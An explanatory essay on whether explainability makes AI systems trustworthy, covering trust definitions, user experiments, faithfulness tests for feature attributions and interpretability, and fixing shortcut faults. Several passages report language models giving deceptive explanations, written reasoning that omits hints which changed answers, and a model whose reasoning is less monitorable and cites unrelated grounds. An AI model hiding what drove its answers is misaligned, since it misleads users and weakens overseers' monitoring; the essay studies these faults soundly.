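# How explainability contributes to the trustworthiness of AI systems

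## What trustworthiness, perceived trustworthiness and explanation mean

Explainable artificial intelligence is the field of research that tries to tell people why AI systems produce the outputs they do. It exists because many systems are opaque. A model may use millions of learned numerical steps to turn a loan application into a credit score, or a scan into a diagnosis, and often even its programmers cannot say which steps mattered. Lenders, courts, hospitals and employers still use such systems. For the field's purposes, an explanation is information about why a system produced an output or behaves as it does, given to someone who can use it. Explainability is the degree to which people can get such explanations for a given system.

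Trust is one of the main reasons people give for wanting explanations. Governments and companies have also made "trustworthy AI" a stated goal. *The epistemologies of trust* (2026), which came out of a discussion among institute leaders at George Washington University, reports no widespread agreement on what the term means and attributes this to the different worldviews of the people who use it.

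Trust is a person's attitude towards a system. Perceived trustworthiness is the person's judgement of how much the system deserves that trust, and this judgement can be too high or too low. Trustworthiness is a property of the system itself and does not depend on whether anyone trusts it.

The same distinctions apply to trust between people. Durán and Pozzi (2025), in *Trust and Trustworthiness in AI*, describe Zholia Alemi, who practised as a psychiatrist for over 20 years without any medical qualification. Her patients very likely trusted her because they did not know this. The opposite error occurs when prejudice about someone's gender, race or class leads a listener to distrust a person who deserves belief. According to Durán and Pozzi, many philosophers take trust to be reliance plus an "extra factor", such as goodwill or commitment. On this view, people merely rely on a lamp, so they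 may be disappointed when it fails to light but are not betrayed. Philosophers disagree about whether anyone can trust an AI system in this fuller sense. Most research on explanations uses a less demanding notion of trust, close to a willingness to depend on the system when it might fail.

### A definition with two conditions

Kästner, Langer and colleagues (2021), in *On the Relation of Trust and Explainability*, gave a definition of trustworthiness meant for people who build systems. A system is trustworthy to a person in a given context if and only if:

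- (a) the system works properly in that context, and
- (b) the person would be justified in believing that it does, if they came to believe it.

"Works properly" is deliberately vague and covers more than the written specification. For example, a hiring system has to be fair to work properly, even if nobody listed fairness among its requirements. Condition (b) is hypothetical. It depends on whether the reasons available to the person would support the belief, even if the person doesn't actually believe anything about the system.

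Three of their cases show how the pieces come apart. A judge puts great trust in a system that assesses defendants, and the system is racist. Condition (a) fails, so the trust is unwarranted. An elderly driver, suspicious of new technology, does not trust a navigation system despite knowing that it works very reliably. Here both conditions hold and only the attitude is missing. Then there is a newly developed cancer detector. The engineer who built it understands it in detail, while the engineer's friend, an oncologist, has no insight into any of its components. Even if the detector works equally well for both of them, it may be trustworthy to the engineer and not to the oncologist, because only the engineer has the reasons that condition (b) asks for. (Whether a good record in testing would serve the oncologist just as well is a separate dispute.)

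Kästner and colleagues think that designers should put trustworthiness ahead of trust. Designers have a good deal of control over whether a system works and what evidence they supply with it. They have much less control over trust, which also depends on marketing, past experience with similar products and what a person's friends think. Designers also have a moral reason to put trustworthiness first, because a racist court system is likely to do more wrong than a sound one, whether or not judges trust either. And people who trust a system that does not work tend to lose that trust after the first serious failure.

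Simion and Kelp (2023), in *Trustworthy artificial intelligence*, hold that an AI system is trustworthy to the degree that it is disposed to meet the obligations that come with its function. On this view, a cancer detector that misses simple tumours falls short even if it works exactly as its flawed design specified. Caltagirone, Conover and colleagues (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Interpersonal Trust and Technological Reliability*, hold that trustworthiness belongs to a network of people and machines, not to the artefact alone. Policy documents more often list requirements. The European Commission's expert group, for example, drew up seven, including transparency. Simion and Kelp object that a bare list gives no reason why some items belong on it and others do not. A list that includes explainability also makes explainable systems more trustworthy by definition, so it cannot be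 used to test whether explainability contributes to trustworthiness. The two conditions of Kästner and colleagues leave two questions open: whether explanations help a system to work properly, and whether they help a person to be justified in thinking that it does.

### Do explanations raise trust?

Much of the literature has been about whether explanations make people trust systems more, rather than about trustworthiness. Kästner and colleagues call the assumption that they do the explainability-trust hypothesis, and word it as follows: "Explainability is a suitable means for facilitating trust in a stakeholder." They quote a dozen papers that assert something similar with little hedging. *Who to Trust, How and Why* (Duenser and Douglas, 2023) reviewed 172 papers that discuss trust alongside principles of AI ethics, and found that 108 of them mentioned trust in connection with transparency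 and explainability. Many assumed that transparency and explainability would build trust, and the existing experimental results were unclear about when they do.

The experiments that Kästner and colleagues collected point in several directions. Some found that explanations raised trust, some found no effect, and in one, too much information eroded it. The authors see three straightforward reasons why an explanation might fail to raise trust:

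1. The person already trusts the system as much as they can.
2. The explanation exposes a problem with the system.
3. The person cannot understand the explanation, or cannot use it to evaluate the system.

An explanation that exposes a problem has failed only if its aim was to increase trust. Visser, Peters and colleagues (2023), in *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI*, point out that explanations can help a person see when a prediction is right and when it is wrong. They argue that research on explainable AI has focused on showing when predictions are right and neglected showing when they are wrong.

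Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, pooled 90 studies and found a positive, statistically significant correlation between explainability and trust. They call the correlation moderate and conclude that explainability contributes to trust but is neither the only factor nor the main one.

This correlation is no evidence about condition (a), however large it is. It relates explainability to a user attitude, which could rise in the same way whether the systems were excellent or were faulty and came with persuasive explanations.

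*The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (Eiband, Buschek and colleagues, 2019) reports a small laboratory study in which explanations, even empty ones, appeared to raise trust in an unchanged system. Thirty people used a mock-up of a nutrition app, with no working algorithm behind it, to plan meals for a mother who dislikes salad. Ten of them saw no explanations. Another ten saw real ones, for instance that the app used age, weight and height to calculate calorie needs. The remaining ten saw empty ones, such as the statement that the app needed these details "because they are necessary for the algorithm". When asked whether the app and its algorithm were trustworthy, the group without explanations gave a median answer of 3 out of 5, and both of the other groups gave 4. For lunch the app recommended a salad, which four people in each group with explanations chose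 and nobody in the group without them did. These results are only suggestive, because each group had ten people, all with a background in IT, and Eiband and colleagues ran no significance tests.

People can also judge a system to be worse than it is. In *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust*, Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (2019) found that people significantly underestimated an image-classification system's accuracy when its explanations made little sense to a human reader, regardless of the accuracy they had seen in use. Sometimes explanations have little effect on how people judge a system. In *How Far Do Capability Cues Travel?*, Mao, Shi and colleagues (2026) showed 270 Reddit users an AI assistant with or without a brief rationale, and the rationale had no reliable effect on how intelligent they thought the assistant was.

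### How people judge a system from cues

*How do we assess the trustworthiness of AI?* (Schlicker, Baum and colleagues, 2025) proposes a model that explains why an empty sentence can work nearly as well as a real one. The core of this trustworthiness assessment model comes from psychological work on how people judge one another. People cannot directly observe whether a stranger is extraverted, so they infer it from cues such as talking a lot and wearing bright colours. According to the model, users likewise cannot observe an AI system's actual trustworthiness, and infer it from cues such as the reported accuracy, the look of the interface, the company's logo, an output that seems odd, or an explanation.

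In the model, actual trustworthiness depends on both the system's characteristics and what the person requires of it. For example, if a light-skinned user and a dark-skinned user both require a system that recognises melanoma with 90% accuracy, a system that is 95% accurate on light skin and 80% accurate on dark skin meets the standard only for the light-skinned user.

How accurate the judgement is depends on four things, two on the system's side and two on the person's. First, the cues have to be relevant. Measured performance on the task is highly relevant, the popularity of the brand is only slightly relevant, and a humanlike manner is irrelevant, since designers can give one to any system. Second, the cues have to be available, and information about the quality of the training data often is not. Third, the person has to detect the cues, and may not if the information is behind a link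 that is hard to see. Finally, the person has to interpret and weigh them sensibly. Lay people, for instance, tend to give more weight to a few experiences of their own than to the results of large-scale testing.

An explanation is one cue among many, and it helps only if it is relevant, meaning that readers can tell explanations of good systems from explanations of bad ones. The placebo sentences in the nutrition app were available and easy to detect, but irrelevant. *Campus AI vs. Commercial AI* (2025) uses the model to study how students and staff see a university chatbot and ChatGPT. It makes the same point about interface design, which can strongly influence perceived trustworthiness while having little to do with the system's actual quality.

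Many cues come from other people, such as a developer's accuracy figures, a certifier's label, or a colleague's report that the tool is good. Schlicker and colleagues call these secondary cues, and note that each reflects the standards of whoever produced it and may be incomplete or even fraudulent, as in the Volkswagen emissions scandal. Explanations are somewhat similar. Duenser and Douglas observe that a user who relies on an explanation still has to trust the developer to have represented the system accurately.

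The model also distinguishes an accurate assessment, which matches the system, from a justified one, which makes proper use of the cues the person had. A normally reliable system may perform badly in an unusual situation without any visible sign. A user who still considers it reliable has then made an inaccurate but justified assessment. This is similar to the gap between the two conditions of Kästner and colleagues, since a person can have good reasons to believe that a system works when it does not.

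Even an accurate judgement may not lead to trust or use. In the model, a person becomes willing to trust once the perceived evidence in favour passes a threshold, which is lower for people who are trusting by temperament. Whether they act on that willingness depends on the stakes. Schlicker and colleagues drew on earlier findings to propose this model, but did not test it as a whole.

### Kinds of explanation

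The word "explanation" covers quite different things, and the differences are easiest to see in a single case. *Trust the Explanation or my Expectation?* (Hunsicker, Duhl and colleagues, 2026) reports an online experiment in which 218 people saw the CVs of six job applicants and an algorithm's score for how well each one suited the post. Half of the participants also saw a bar chart showing, on a scale from −2 to +2, how much each of five items had raised or lowered the score: work experience, type of education, final grade, office software and English.

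A chart like this shows a feature attribution, which scores how much each input feature contributed to an output. LIME and SHAP are the best-known methods for computing these scores from a real model (the chart in this study was designed by hand). For an image classifier, the attribution is usually a heat map over the picture. A counterfactual explanation would show the applicant what change to the input would have changed the output, for example that one more year of experience would have raised the score above the cut-off. An example-based explanation would show similar applicants whom the system had scored before. A textual rationale would give the reasons in sentences, which large language models can now write fluently on request.

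These are local explanations, because they concern a single output. A global explanation describes how the system behaves across all its inputs, for instance by showing which features matter most.

Explanations also differ in where they come from. An inherently interpretable model, such as a short set of rules or a points table, is simple enough that a person can see how it works by reading it. A post hoc explanation comes from applying a separate method to an opaque model after training. With neural networks, researchers can also examine the activations, the numbers the network computes between its input and its output, and try to work out what they represent.

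An explanation is faithful if it correctly describes what drove the system's behaviour. A post hoc explanation can be unfaithful but still sound right and persuade people. Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025), in *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*, found that deceptive explanations changed people's beliefs about misinformation more often than honest ones did.

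### From an explanation to a better system

Kästner and colleagues argue that explainability contributes to trustworthiness. Understanding a system often helps to justify a belief about how well it works, and accurate explanations can provide that understanding, so they can help to meet condition (b). Kästner and colleagues stress that this point is theoretical, because whether a belief would be justified is a question for epistemology that a survey of users could not settle.

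The argument is plausible, but it addresses only condition (b), and by Kästner and colleagues' own definition a system must meet both conditions to be trustworthy. An accurate explanation of the racist court system gives the judge a good reason to stop relying on it, but the system remains as untrustworthy as before. On this argument alone, explanations can make a system trustworthy only if it already works. Kästner and colleagues mention in passing that developers use explanation methods for debugging, but only as a reason why explanations might lower trust, and they do not ask whether the debugging succeeds.

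An explanation makes a system work better only if somebody acts on it, which takes several steps, any of which can fail.

Someone must first notice a fault, and the hiring experiment gave participants a fair chance to do so. For half of the applicants, the algorithm's score was 40% too low, and the chart's bars erred in the same direction. One applicant had an above-average final grade and fluent English, but the chart showed both as counting against them. Anyone who compared the chart with the CV could have seen that something was wrong. On average, though, participants who saw the charts stayed closer to the wrong scores than those who didn't, which researchers call overreliance. They also reported understanding the algorithm better (3.04 against 2.58 on a five-point scale) but rated its competence about the same.

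Hunsicker and colleagues designed the low scores to mimic real failures, such as errors in reading the data or biases in the training set. Either could produce a chart in which a good grade counts against the applicant. The software may have read the grading scale backwards, or the model may have learned from unfair past decisions. The developer cannot tell from the chart alone whether to correct a few lines of code or find different data.

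Someone who finds the cause of a problem also needs the power to act on it. A recruiter can override one score but cannot retrain the model, and a rejected applicant can do neither, so they have to report what they know to someone who can make the change. The trustworthiness assessment model includes this step. A user files a bug report, the designers take it as a sign that the system is worse than they thought, and they change it. This is the point in the assessment model where a change in someone's opinion of the system leads to a change in the system.

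Whether the recruiter's override improves the system depends on what "system" means. The override leads the firm to a better decision but doesn't change the model. If the "system" in condition (a) includes the people who work with the model, roughly as Caltagirone and colleagues and Duenser and Douglas would define it, then catching an error improves the system, though someone has to do so again for every case. Such gains seem modest so far. The meta-analysis *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (2026) found that people perform only slightly better with AI advice and explanations than with AI advice alone.

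Last, someone has to test the change. A repair that helps one group of applicants may hurt another, and retraining can make a model's charts look more sensible without improving its scores. The test has to measure whether the system works properly for its purpose, which in hiring includes fairness as well as accuracy, and it has to use applicants whose data was not used in the repair. Even a successful test does not show that the explanation helped, since the developers might have found the same fault from the error rates alone. Showing that would require giving comparable teams the same faulty system, some with explanations and some without, and counting the errors that remain when they finish.

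## Checking that an explanation is true of the system

Anyone who acts on an explanation relies on it to be faithful. A false explanation can be worse than none, because it misdirects their effort. Suppose an explanation wrongly traces a credit model's bad decisions to postcodes. A developer who believes it will remove postcodes from the data and stop looking for the real fault, which will remain. Other false explanations may lead a rejected applicant to pay off a debt that didn't affect the decision, or a regulator to clear a model that uses information the law forbids.

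Testers cannot judge whether an explanation is faithful by how sensible it looks, because a faithful explanation of a faulty model will often look absurd. The hiring chart, for example, showed a good grade lowering an applicant's score. A chart that showed the grade raising the score would have convinced more people but described the faulty score less accurately.

Testers usually can't compare an explanation with the right answer, because the true causes of a model's behaviour are usually unknown (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026, *Would this change your answer?*). They instead check for results they would expect if the explanation were faithful. Deleting a feature that the explanation lists as important should change the output. Scrambling the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, should change the explanation. A person who has read the explanation should be better at predicting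 what the system will do with a different input.

### Deleting the features said to matter

A deletion test checks a feature attribution by removing the feature with the highest score, then the next, and recording how quickly the output falls. If it falls no faster than when features are removed at random, the ranking does not identify the features that mattered to the output. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) lists procedures of this kind among the established ways to assess saliency maps, the heat maps that mark the important parts of an image.

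Removing information from an input is hard in practice because most models need a value for every feature. The tester has to replace the original value, for example by painting pixels grey or substituting an average for an applicant's income. The model may then react to the strangeness of the altered input rather than to the missing information. Deletion also gives confusing results when features can substitute for each other.

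### Equal scores for AND and OR

The attribution method SHAP approximates the Shapley value, which comes from game theory, where it divides a team's winnings among its members. To apply it to a model, start from a baseline input and switch the features to their actual values one at a time. Note how much the output changes when each feature joins, and average that change over every possible order of joining. For a model with *n* features, the score of feature *i* is

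φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over every set S of the other features, and v(S) is the output when only the features in S have their actual values. With two features there are only two orders, and each counts for half.

For example, two models might each take two inputs, x1 and x2. One outputs 1 only if both inputs are 1 (AND), and the other outputs 1 if at least one input is 1 (OR). The actual value of each input is 1, and its baseline value is 0.

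| Features at their actual value | x1 AND x2 | x1 OR x2 |
|---|---|---|
| neither | 0 | 0 |
| x1 only | 0 | 1 |
| x2 only | 0 | 1 |
| both | 1 | 1 |

In the AND model, switching x1 from 0 to 1 before x2 leaves the output at 0, and switching it after x2 raises the output from 0 to 1, so x1's score is ½ × 0 + ½ × 1 = 0.5. In the OR model, switching x1 first raises the output from 0 to 1, and switching it second leaves the output at 1, so its score is ½ × 1 + ½ × 0 = 0.5. The calculations are the same for x2, so all four scores are 0.5. But with both inputs at 1, setting x1 back to 0 changes the AND model's output to 0 and leaves the OR model's output at 1.

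Two systems can give the same explanation for a decision but require different changes to reverse it. Suppose one lender refuses applicants who have both a missed payment and a short employment history, and another refuses applicants who have at least one of these problems. An applicant with both problems would get the same bar chart from each lender, showing how much each problem contributed to the refusal. But fixing only one problem would get the applicant a loan from the first lender and not the second.

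The arithmetic is correct. Shapley values divide the difference between the output and the baseline among the features, and since the two features have identical roles, each gets half. But the applicant needed to know what would happen if one feature changed, which these values don't show. A deletion test isn't enough either, because deleting one feature from the OR model suggests that the feature was irrelevant, even though it was enough to cause the refusal by itself.

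### Impossibility theorems for feature attribution

A better attribution method, or a cleverer way of reading the scores, might seem to be the answer. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that for a large class of methods no way of reading the scores can be relied on to work. The class contains every method with two properties:

- **Completeness:** the scores add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output over the baseline.
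- **Linearity:** if the model is just a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, then each feature gets the score it would have got from its own function alone.

SHAP has both properties. So does Integrated Gradients, a popular method for neural networks that adds up the slope of the output along a path from the baseline to the actual input.

The theorem also makes two assumptions. First, the feature must be able to vary continuously around the example being explained, and part of the baseline must lie outside the neighbourhood the user is asking about. Second, the class of possible models must be flexible enough to include, for any model's behaviour inside the neighbourhood, models that behave the same way there and continue outside it in any of a range of simple shapes made of straight pieces. Ordinary neural networks of reasonable size meet this second condition, but linear models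 do not, and most attribution methods give the right answer for them.

Now suppose a user wants to know whether the output rises or falls as an applicant's income goes up, and decides by looking at the score for income. Call the user's guaranteed chance of being right about rising models the specificity, and the guaranteed chance of being right about falling models the sensitivity. "Guaranteed" means the lowest chance across all the models in the class. The theorem states that

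specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity.

Someone who ignores the score and tosses a coin gets 0.5 on both, which already meets this limit. No rule for reading the score is guaranteed to do better.

The proof works because the score depends on what the model does at the baseline, which may be far from the applicant. Bilodeau and colleagues can give income any score by changing the model there, without changing its behaviour near the applicant. Income can therefore receive the same score in a model where it helps the applicant as in one where it hurts.

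A guarantee concerns the worst case, and the models people train in practice might be easier to interpret. Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets. For 20 examples per dataset, they checked whether one could tell from the attribution scores if raising a feature would raise the output, and if the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Simpler methods that use only the model's behaviour near the example, including LIME and the plain gradient (the slope of the output at that point), did much better on some of the tabular tasks. On images, every method did about as well as guessing.

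People do draw the inferences that the theorem rules out. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials in which researchers took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility criterion had no effect on the trial's survival results. They recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know, then changing the input and rerunning the model, many times if necessary. They calculate that, provided the model's output cannot change too steeply, about 20,000 runs would show whether it reacts to small changes in ten pixels of a watermark, with no false alarms and over 90% sensitivity. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features, so the method is practical only for narrow questions.

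*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) gives another impossibility result, which holds even for very simple functions with a single group of correlated features. It also proves that scoring groups of features can succeed where scoring individual features fails. So the theorems don't rule out better methods, but a standard SHAP chart for a neural network is weak evidence about what would happen if a feature changed.

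### Randomising the model

In the 2010s, researchers proposed many ways of making saliency maps and often chose among them by how good the maps looked. Adebayo and colleagues devised two tests that do not depend on appearance. In one, they replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output down, and compared the maps before and after. In the other, they shuffled the labels of the training images, trained a new network until it had memorised over 95% of the shuffled labels, and compared its maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels. If the map for a CT scan stays the same when the network is trained on randomly assigned diagnoses, the map cannot explain how the scan relates to the diagnosis.

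Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM, both widely used, failed the test. Their maps hardly changed however much of the network was randomized, and closely resembled the output of an edge detector, which traces outlines without using a trained model. The plain gradient and GradCAM passed. Integrated Gradients gave a mixed result. The outline of a bird was still visible after several blocks of the network had been randomized, so a person judging by eye could have mistaken the map for a real explanation, but the signs of the scores, for or against the label, no longer matched the originals.

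Later work has qualified these results. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the outcome depends on the images used. When the test images contained several objects and only one of them determined the label, Guided Backpropagation highlighted the right object and passed. Passing also shows only that a map depends on the weights, and such a map can still mislead. The gradient passed in 2018, but in the image experiments of Bilodeau and colleagues it was no better than guessing.

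### The dead salmon

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) extends this criticism to most methods researchers use to study neural networks. The title refers to a 2009 neuroscience experiment. Researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and ran a standard analysis, which reported brain activity related to the people's emotions. The analysis had made thousands of comparisons without correcting for positive results that occur by chance.

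For the AI equivalent, the paper gives BERT, a language model, random weights, so that it has learned nothing. It then feeds the network 300 film reviews and checks whether its activations indicate which reviews are positive. Many activations correlate with the answer at the usual level of significance, but correcting for the number of comparisons would remove these chance correlations. A probe, a small classifier trained to read a label off the activations, also does better than chance. This result is harder to dismiss, but it has a simple cause. Random weights scramble the words of a review without erasing them, so the probe can learn which scrambled patterns go with praise. Its success is therefore evidence about the words and the probe, but little evidence about what the network computes.

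The proposed remedy is to run the same analysis on many randomised copies of the network and ask how often they do as well as the real one. With B random copies, the p-value is

p = (1 + number of random copies that score at least as well) / (B + 1).

Even 20 copies are enough to reach p < 0.05. The paper applies the test with 100 copies to three claims of the kind that researchers often make from probes:

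- **Sentiment in BERT:** every layer of the trained model beat random guessing by a wide margin, but none was statistically distinguishable from the random copies.
- **Parts of speech in BERT:** only the middle layers did significantly better than the random copies.
- **The location of places in Pythia-160m, a small language model:** the final layers were clearly better than the random copies, so training had added something. Much of the geographical information was already in the numbers that stand for each word before the first layer.

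A network can pass this test and still have several incompatible explanations. The paper's example is close to the OR model above. A network copies its input to two internal units, A and B, and outputs 1 if either of them is 1. A researcher who switches off B finds that A alone reproduces the behaviour, and may conclude that A is the mechanism. A colleague who switches off A reaches the same conclusion about B. Both explanations fit every ordinary input and are equally simple. To show that both are wrong, someone has to force each unit to 1 in turn while the input is 0. When A is forced to 1, the network outputs 1, but the explanation that mentions only B predicts 0. Forcing B to 1 rules out the explanation that mentions only A in the same way.

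The paper therefore recommends that researchers treat an explanation as a statistical estimate. They should state which questions it is meant to answer, which kinds of explanation they considered, how they measured error and how uncertain the result is. If several explanations fit equally well, they should report all of them. This would also make it harder for an interested party to publish only the explanation that suits it. Such reporting does not replace the experiment needed to decide between rival explanations, though. The researcher in the example knew which units to force, but finding the right interventions in a large network is an unsolved problem.

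### Predicting what the system will do next

A faithful explanation should help someone predict what the system will do when the input changes, a property researchers call counterfactual simulatability. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) describes a test of this property in two phases. First, a predictor, which may be a person or another model, sees an input, the system's answer and a changed input, and predicts the new answer. The predictor then sees the explanation as well and predicts again, so any improvement is due to the explanation.

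The two lenders show why this test is useful. Two bars of 0.5 would not help anyone predict what happens when an applicant fixes one problem. Someone told that "either problem is enough for a refusal" would know that the applicant would still be refused.

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, ran the test on 18 language models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model answered questions such as whether a patient has heart disease, and explained its answer. The changed inputs were mostly other real records that differed in one or two features, 7,000 pairs in all, and five other models acted as predictors. Mayne and colleagues report the improvement as a share of the largest improvement possible:

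gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

For example, an explanation that raises accuracy from 80% to 85% removes a quarter of the errors, so its gain is 25%. The measured gains ranged from 11% to 37%, so every model's explanations contained some information. A model's own explanations also helped more than those from other models that had given the same answer, even when the other models were stronger.

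Some explanations made prediction worse. Between 5% and 15%, depending on the model, led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one case GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car kill four men and swerving into four women. It did not swerve, and its explanation cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the men and women changed places, it swerved. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), which uses human participants as well as models, also notes that explanations can occasionally mislead the person predicting.

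Other kinds of explanation can fail the test. Karvonen and colleagues studied three tools for reading a model's activations, including natural language autoencoders, which describe activations in words, and found that none of them helped a predictor.

The result depends heavily on which changed inputs the tester chooses. If they are too similar to the original, the predictor hardly needs the explanation, but if they are too different, the predictor needs information the explanation doesn't cover. An explanation can also lead to good predictions on typical cases by citing a feature that merely tends to accompany the real cause.

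### A language model's written reasoning

Many language models now write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, and people read it as an explanation of the answer. But this reasoning is also text generated by the model, and it may leave out what decided the answer. To measure how often this happens, researchers ask a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint added, such as a remark that the user favours option B. If the answer changes to match the hint, the hint presumably caused the change, and the researchers check whether the written reasoning mentions it.

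*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested 12 open-weight models on 498 questions with six kinds of hint. When a hint changed a model's answer, the model's reasoning acknowledged the hint between 39.7% of the time (Seed-1.6-Flash) and 89.9% of the time (DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale). The rate also varied with the kind of hint, and was only 53.9% for user opinions. Young also describes an earlier study that tested DeepSeek-R1, a model from January 2025, on 445 logic puzzles. The model's reasoning acknowledged harmful hints 94.6% of the time and helpful ones less than 2% of the time.

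A reader who sees only the final answer learns even less. In a keyword search, Young found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts and 28.6% of the answers. Young interprets this as models suppressing what they had recognised, but a short answer leaves out most of the reasoning anyway.

The exact percentages depend on what counts as an acknowledgement. In *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026), Young applied three classifiers to identical data and got overall rates of 74.4%, 82.6% and 69.7%. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first under one classifier and seventh under another. Some classifiers count any mention of the hint, while others count only a statement that the answer depended on it. Figures from different studies are therefore comparable only if the studies used the same classifier.

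Deletion tests can also be misleading. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) measured how much two models' answers changed when their written reasoning was removed. The more faithful model's answers changed less, although one would expect a larger change when the reasoning drives the answers.

Written reasoning can also become less useful from one model to the next. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the company's *Safety overview* (2026) reported that the model was less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Monitorability here is how well a second model can work out facts about the first model's behaviour, such as whether a hint changed its answer. According to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a monitor that saw only the written reasoning did worse with Astra than with Sol for most lengths of reasoning, mainly because Astra wrote less and sometimes almost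 nothing. The gap narrowed when Astra's reasoning was longer.

Short reasoning is incomplete but not necessarily false. The results on two sets of tasks were more troubling because the gap remained even when the reasoning was longer. The testers had made a change that shifted Astra's answers, but in its reasoning Astra gave grounds that appeared unrelated to the change. On one of these sets, which covered health questions, Astra's final answers mentioned the change more often than Sol's did, so a monitor would have done well to read the final answers as well as the reasoning.

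### Using models that need no separate explanation

Rudin (2018) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that courts, hospitals and lenders should avoid these difficulties by using inherently interpretable models, such as short lists of rules, instead of explaining opaque ones. An interpretable model is its own explanation, so the explanation is automatically faithful.

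In her case against post hoc explanation, Rudin defines an explanation as a second, simpler model that imitates the original. If the imitation were perfect, nobody would need the original, so she argues that the imitation must be wrong in some cases. An explanation that agrees with the original 90% of the time is wrong the other 10%. Users cannot tell which cases are wrong, so Rudin concludes that they can trust neither model.

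Even a close imitation may work differently from the original. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a proprietary system that US courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica approximated its scores with a linear model that included race, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin replies that age and criminal record are correlated with race, so a model that uses race could imitate COMPAS fairly well even if COMPAS used only age and record. Comparing the two on ordinary cases would not reveal this difference. People with access to COMPAS could detect it by changing only a defendant's race and seeing whether the score changed, but others cannot run that test.

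Rudin rejects the usual defence of opaque models, that they are more accurate, when the data consist of meaningful features such as age or number of arrests. A model with three rules, based only on age and past crimes, predicted rearrest as accurately as COMPAS, which needs more than 130 pieces of information. If clerks get 1% of entries wrong, more than half of all COMPAS forms will contain a mistake. When Rudin's team predicted failures in New York's electricity grid, the choice of algorithm changed performance by at most 1%, but being able to read the models helped the team find errors in the data and improve the predictions significantly.

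Rudin's argument is strong for decisions like these, but the logical point proves less than it seems to, because an explanation can be incomplete without being false. "You would have got the loan if your income had been 5,000 higher" describes a tiny part of a model, and anyone with access can check it by running the model once. Explanations that are sometimes wrong can also be useful. The imperfect explanations that Mayne and colleagues tested still removed up to about a third of the predictors' errors. Rudin's worry does apply to the minority of explanations that mislead, since a user facing a single decision cannot know whether its explanation is one of them.

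The evidence on accuracy also covers only part of the field, mainly tables of data. Rudin accepts that deep learning brings major gains in computer vision, though she thinks designers can build some interpretability into vision models without losing accuracy. Nobody has a short list of rules that can summarise a patient's notes or write software. For such tasks the choice is between an opaque model and no model, and following Rudin's advice would sometimes mean using no model. Interpretable models also face a commercial obstacle, because a company can charge for each prediction from a secret model but could hardly charge for three rules that anyone could copy. Rudin sees no way around this except through policy.

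Interpretability is also a matter of degree. Rudin cites the finding that people can handle about seven items at once, so a list of 200 rules may be as hard to grasp as a network. A readable model can still be a bad one. The three rules for predicting rearrest do not mention race, and a judge could read them without learning that age and criminal record are correlated with race. To find out whether the rules treat groups differently, someone would have to apply them to real defendants and compare the results.

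## Using explanations to find and repair faults in predictive models

Classifiers and risk scores often fail because of a spurious correlation, a pattern that predicts the answer in the training data but has no stable link to it elsewhere. A model that relies on such a pattern has learned what researchers call a shortcut. Explanations can help developers find and remove shortcuts, in a cycle of five steps:

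1. Explain some of the model's outputs.
2. Form a hypothesis about the fault, for example that the model reads a label in the corner of the image.
3. Test the hypothesis by changing only the suspected feature and running the model again.
4. Change the training data, the training method or the model.
5. Test the new model on data where the shortcut no longer works.

The third step protects developers from unfaithful explanations, because a wrong hypothesis should fail at that step. The last step matters because the usual test uses data from the same source as the training data, which can favour the faulty model.

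### A hospital marker

Suppose a hospital has 1,000 chest X-rays, half of which show disease. A marker appears on 475 of the 500 diseased X-rays and 25 of the 500 healthy ones, perhaps because staff use a different machine for very sick patients. A model that uses only the marker classifies every X-ray with a marker as diseased and the rest as healthy. It is right about 475 diseased and 475 healthy X-rays, which gives it an accuracy of 95%.

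At a second hospital, the marker is unrelated to disease. If it appears on 30% of all X-rays there, the model correctly classifies 30% of the diseased X-rays and 70% of the healthy ones. With equal numbers of each, its accuracy is 50%, and it would be the same however often the marker appeared. A repaired model that relies on the lungs is 88% accurate at both hospitals.

| | First hospital | Second hospital |
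|---|---|---|
| Marker model | 95% | 50% |
| Repaired model | 88% | 88% |

To a developer with data only from the first hospital, the repair looks like a loss of seven percentage points of accuracy. Testing on held-out X-rays from that hospital doesn't help, because the marker follows the same pattern in them. The fault shows up only in the 50 X-rays where the marker points to the wrong diagnosis, 25 diseased ones without it and 25 healthy ones with it. The marker model gets all 50 wrong, while the repaired model gets about 44 right if its errors are unrelated to the marker. But to pick out these 50 X-rays, the developer has to know that the marker matters, for example from a heat map that highlights it.

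### Asthma and pneumonia

One of the earliest cases, involving a different kind of fault, comes from a large research project in the mid-1990s. It trained models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others as outpatients. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that neural networks were the most accurate. On one dataset they had an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. AUC is the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a patient who died than to one who survived.

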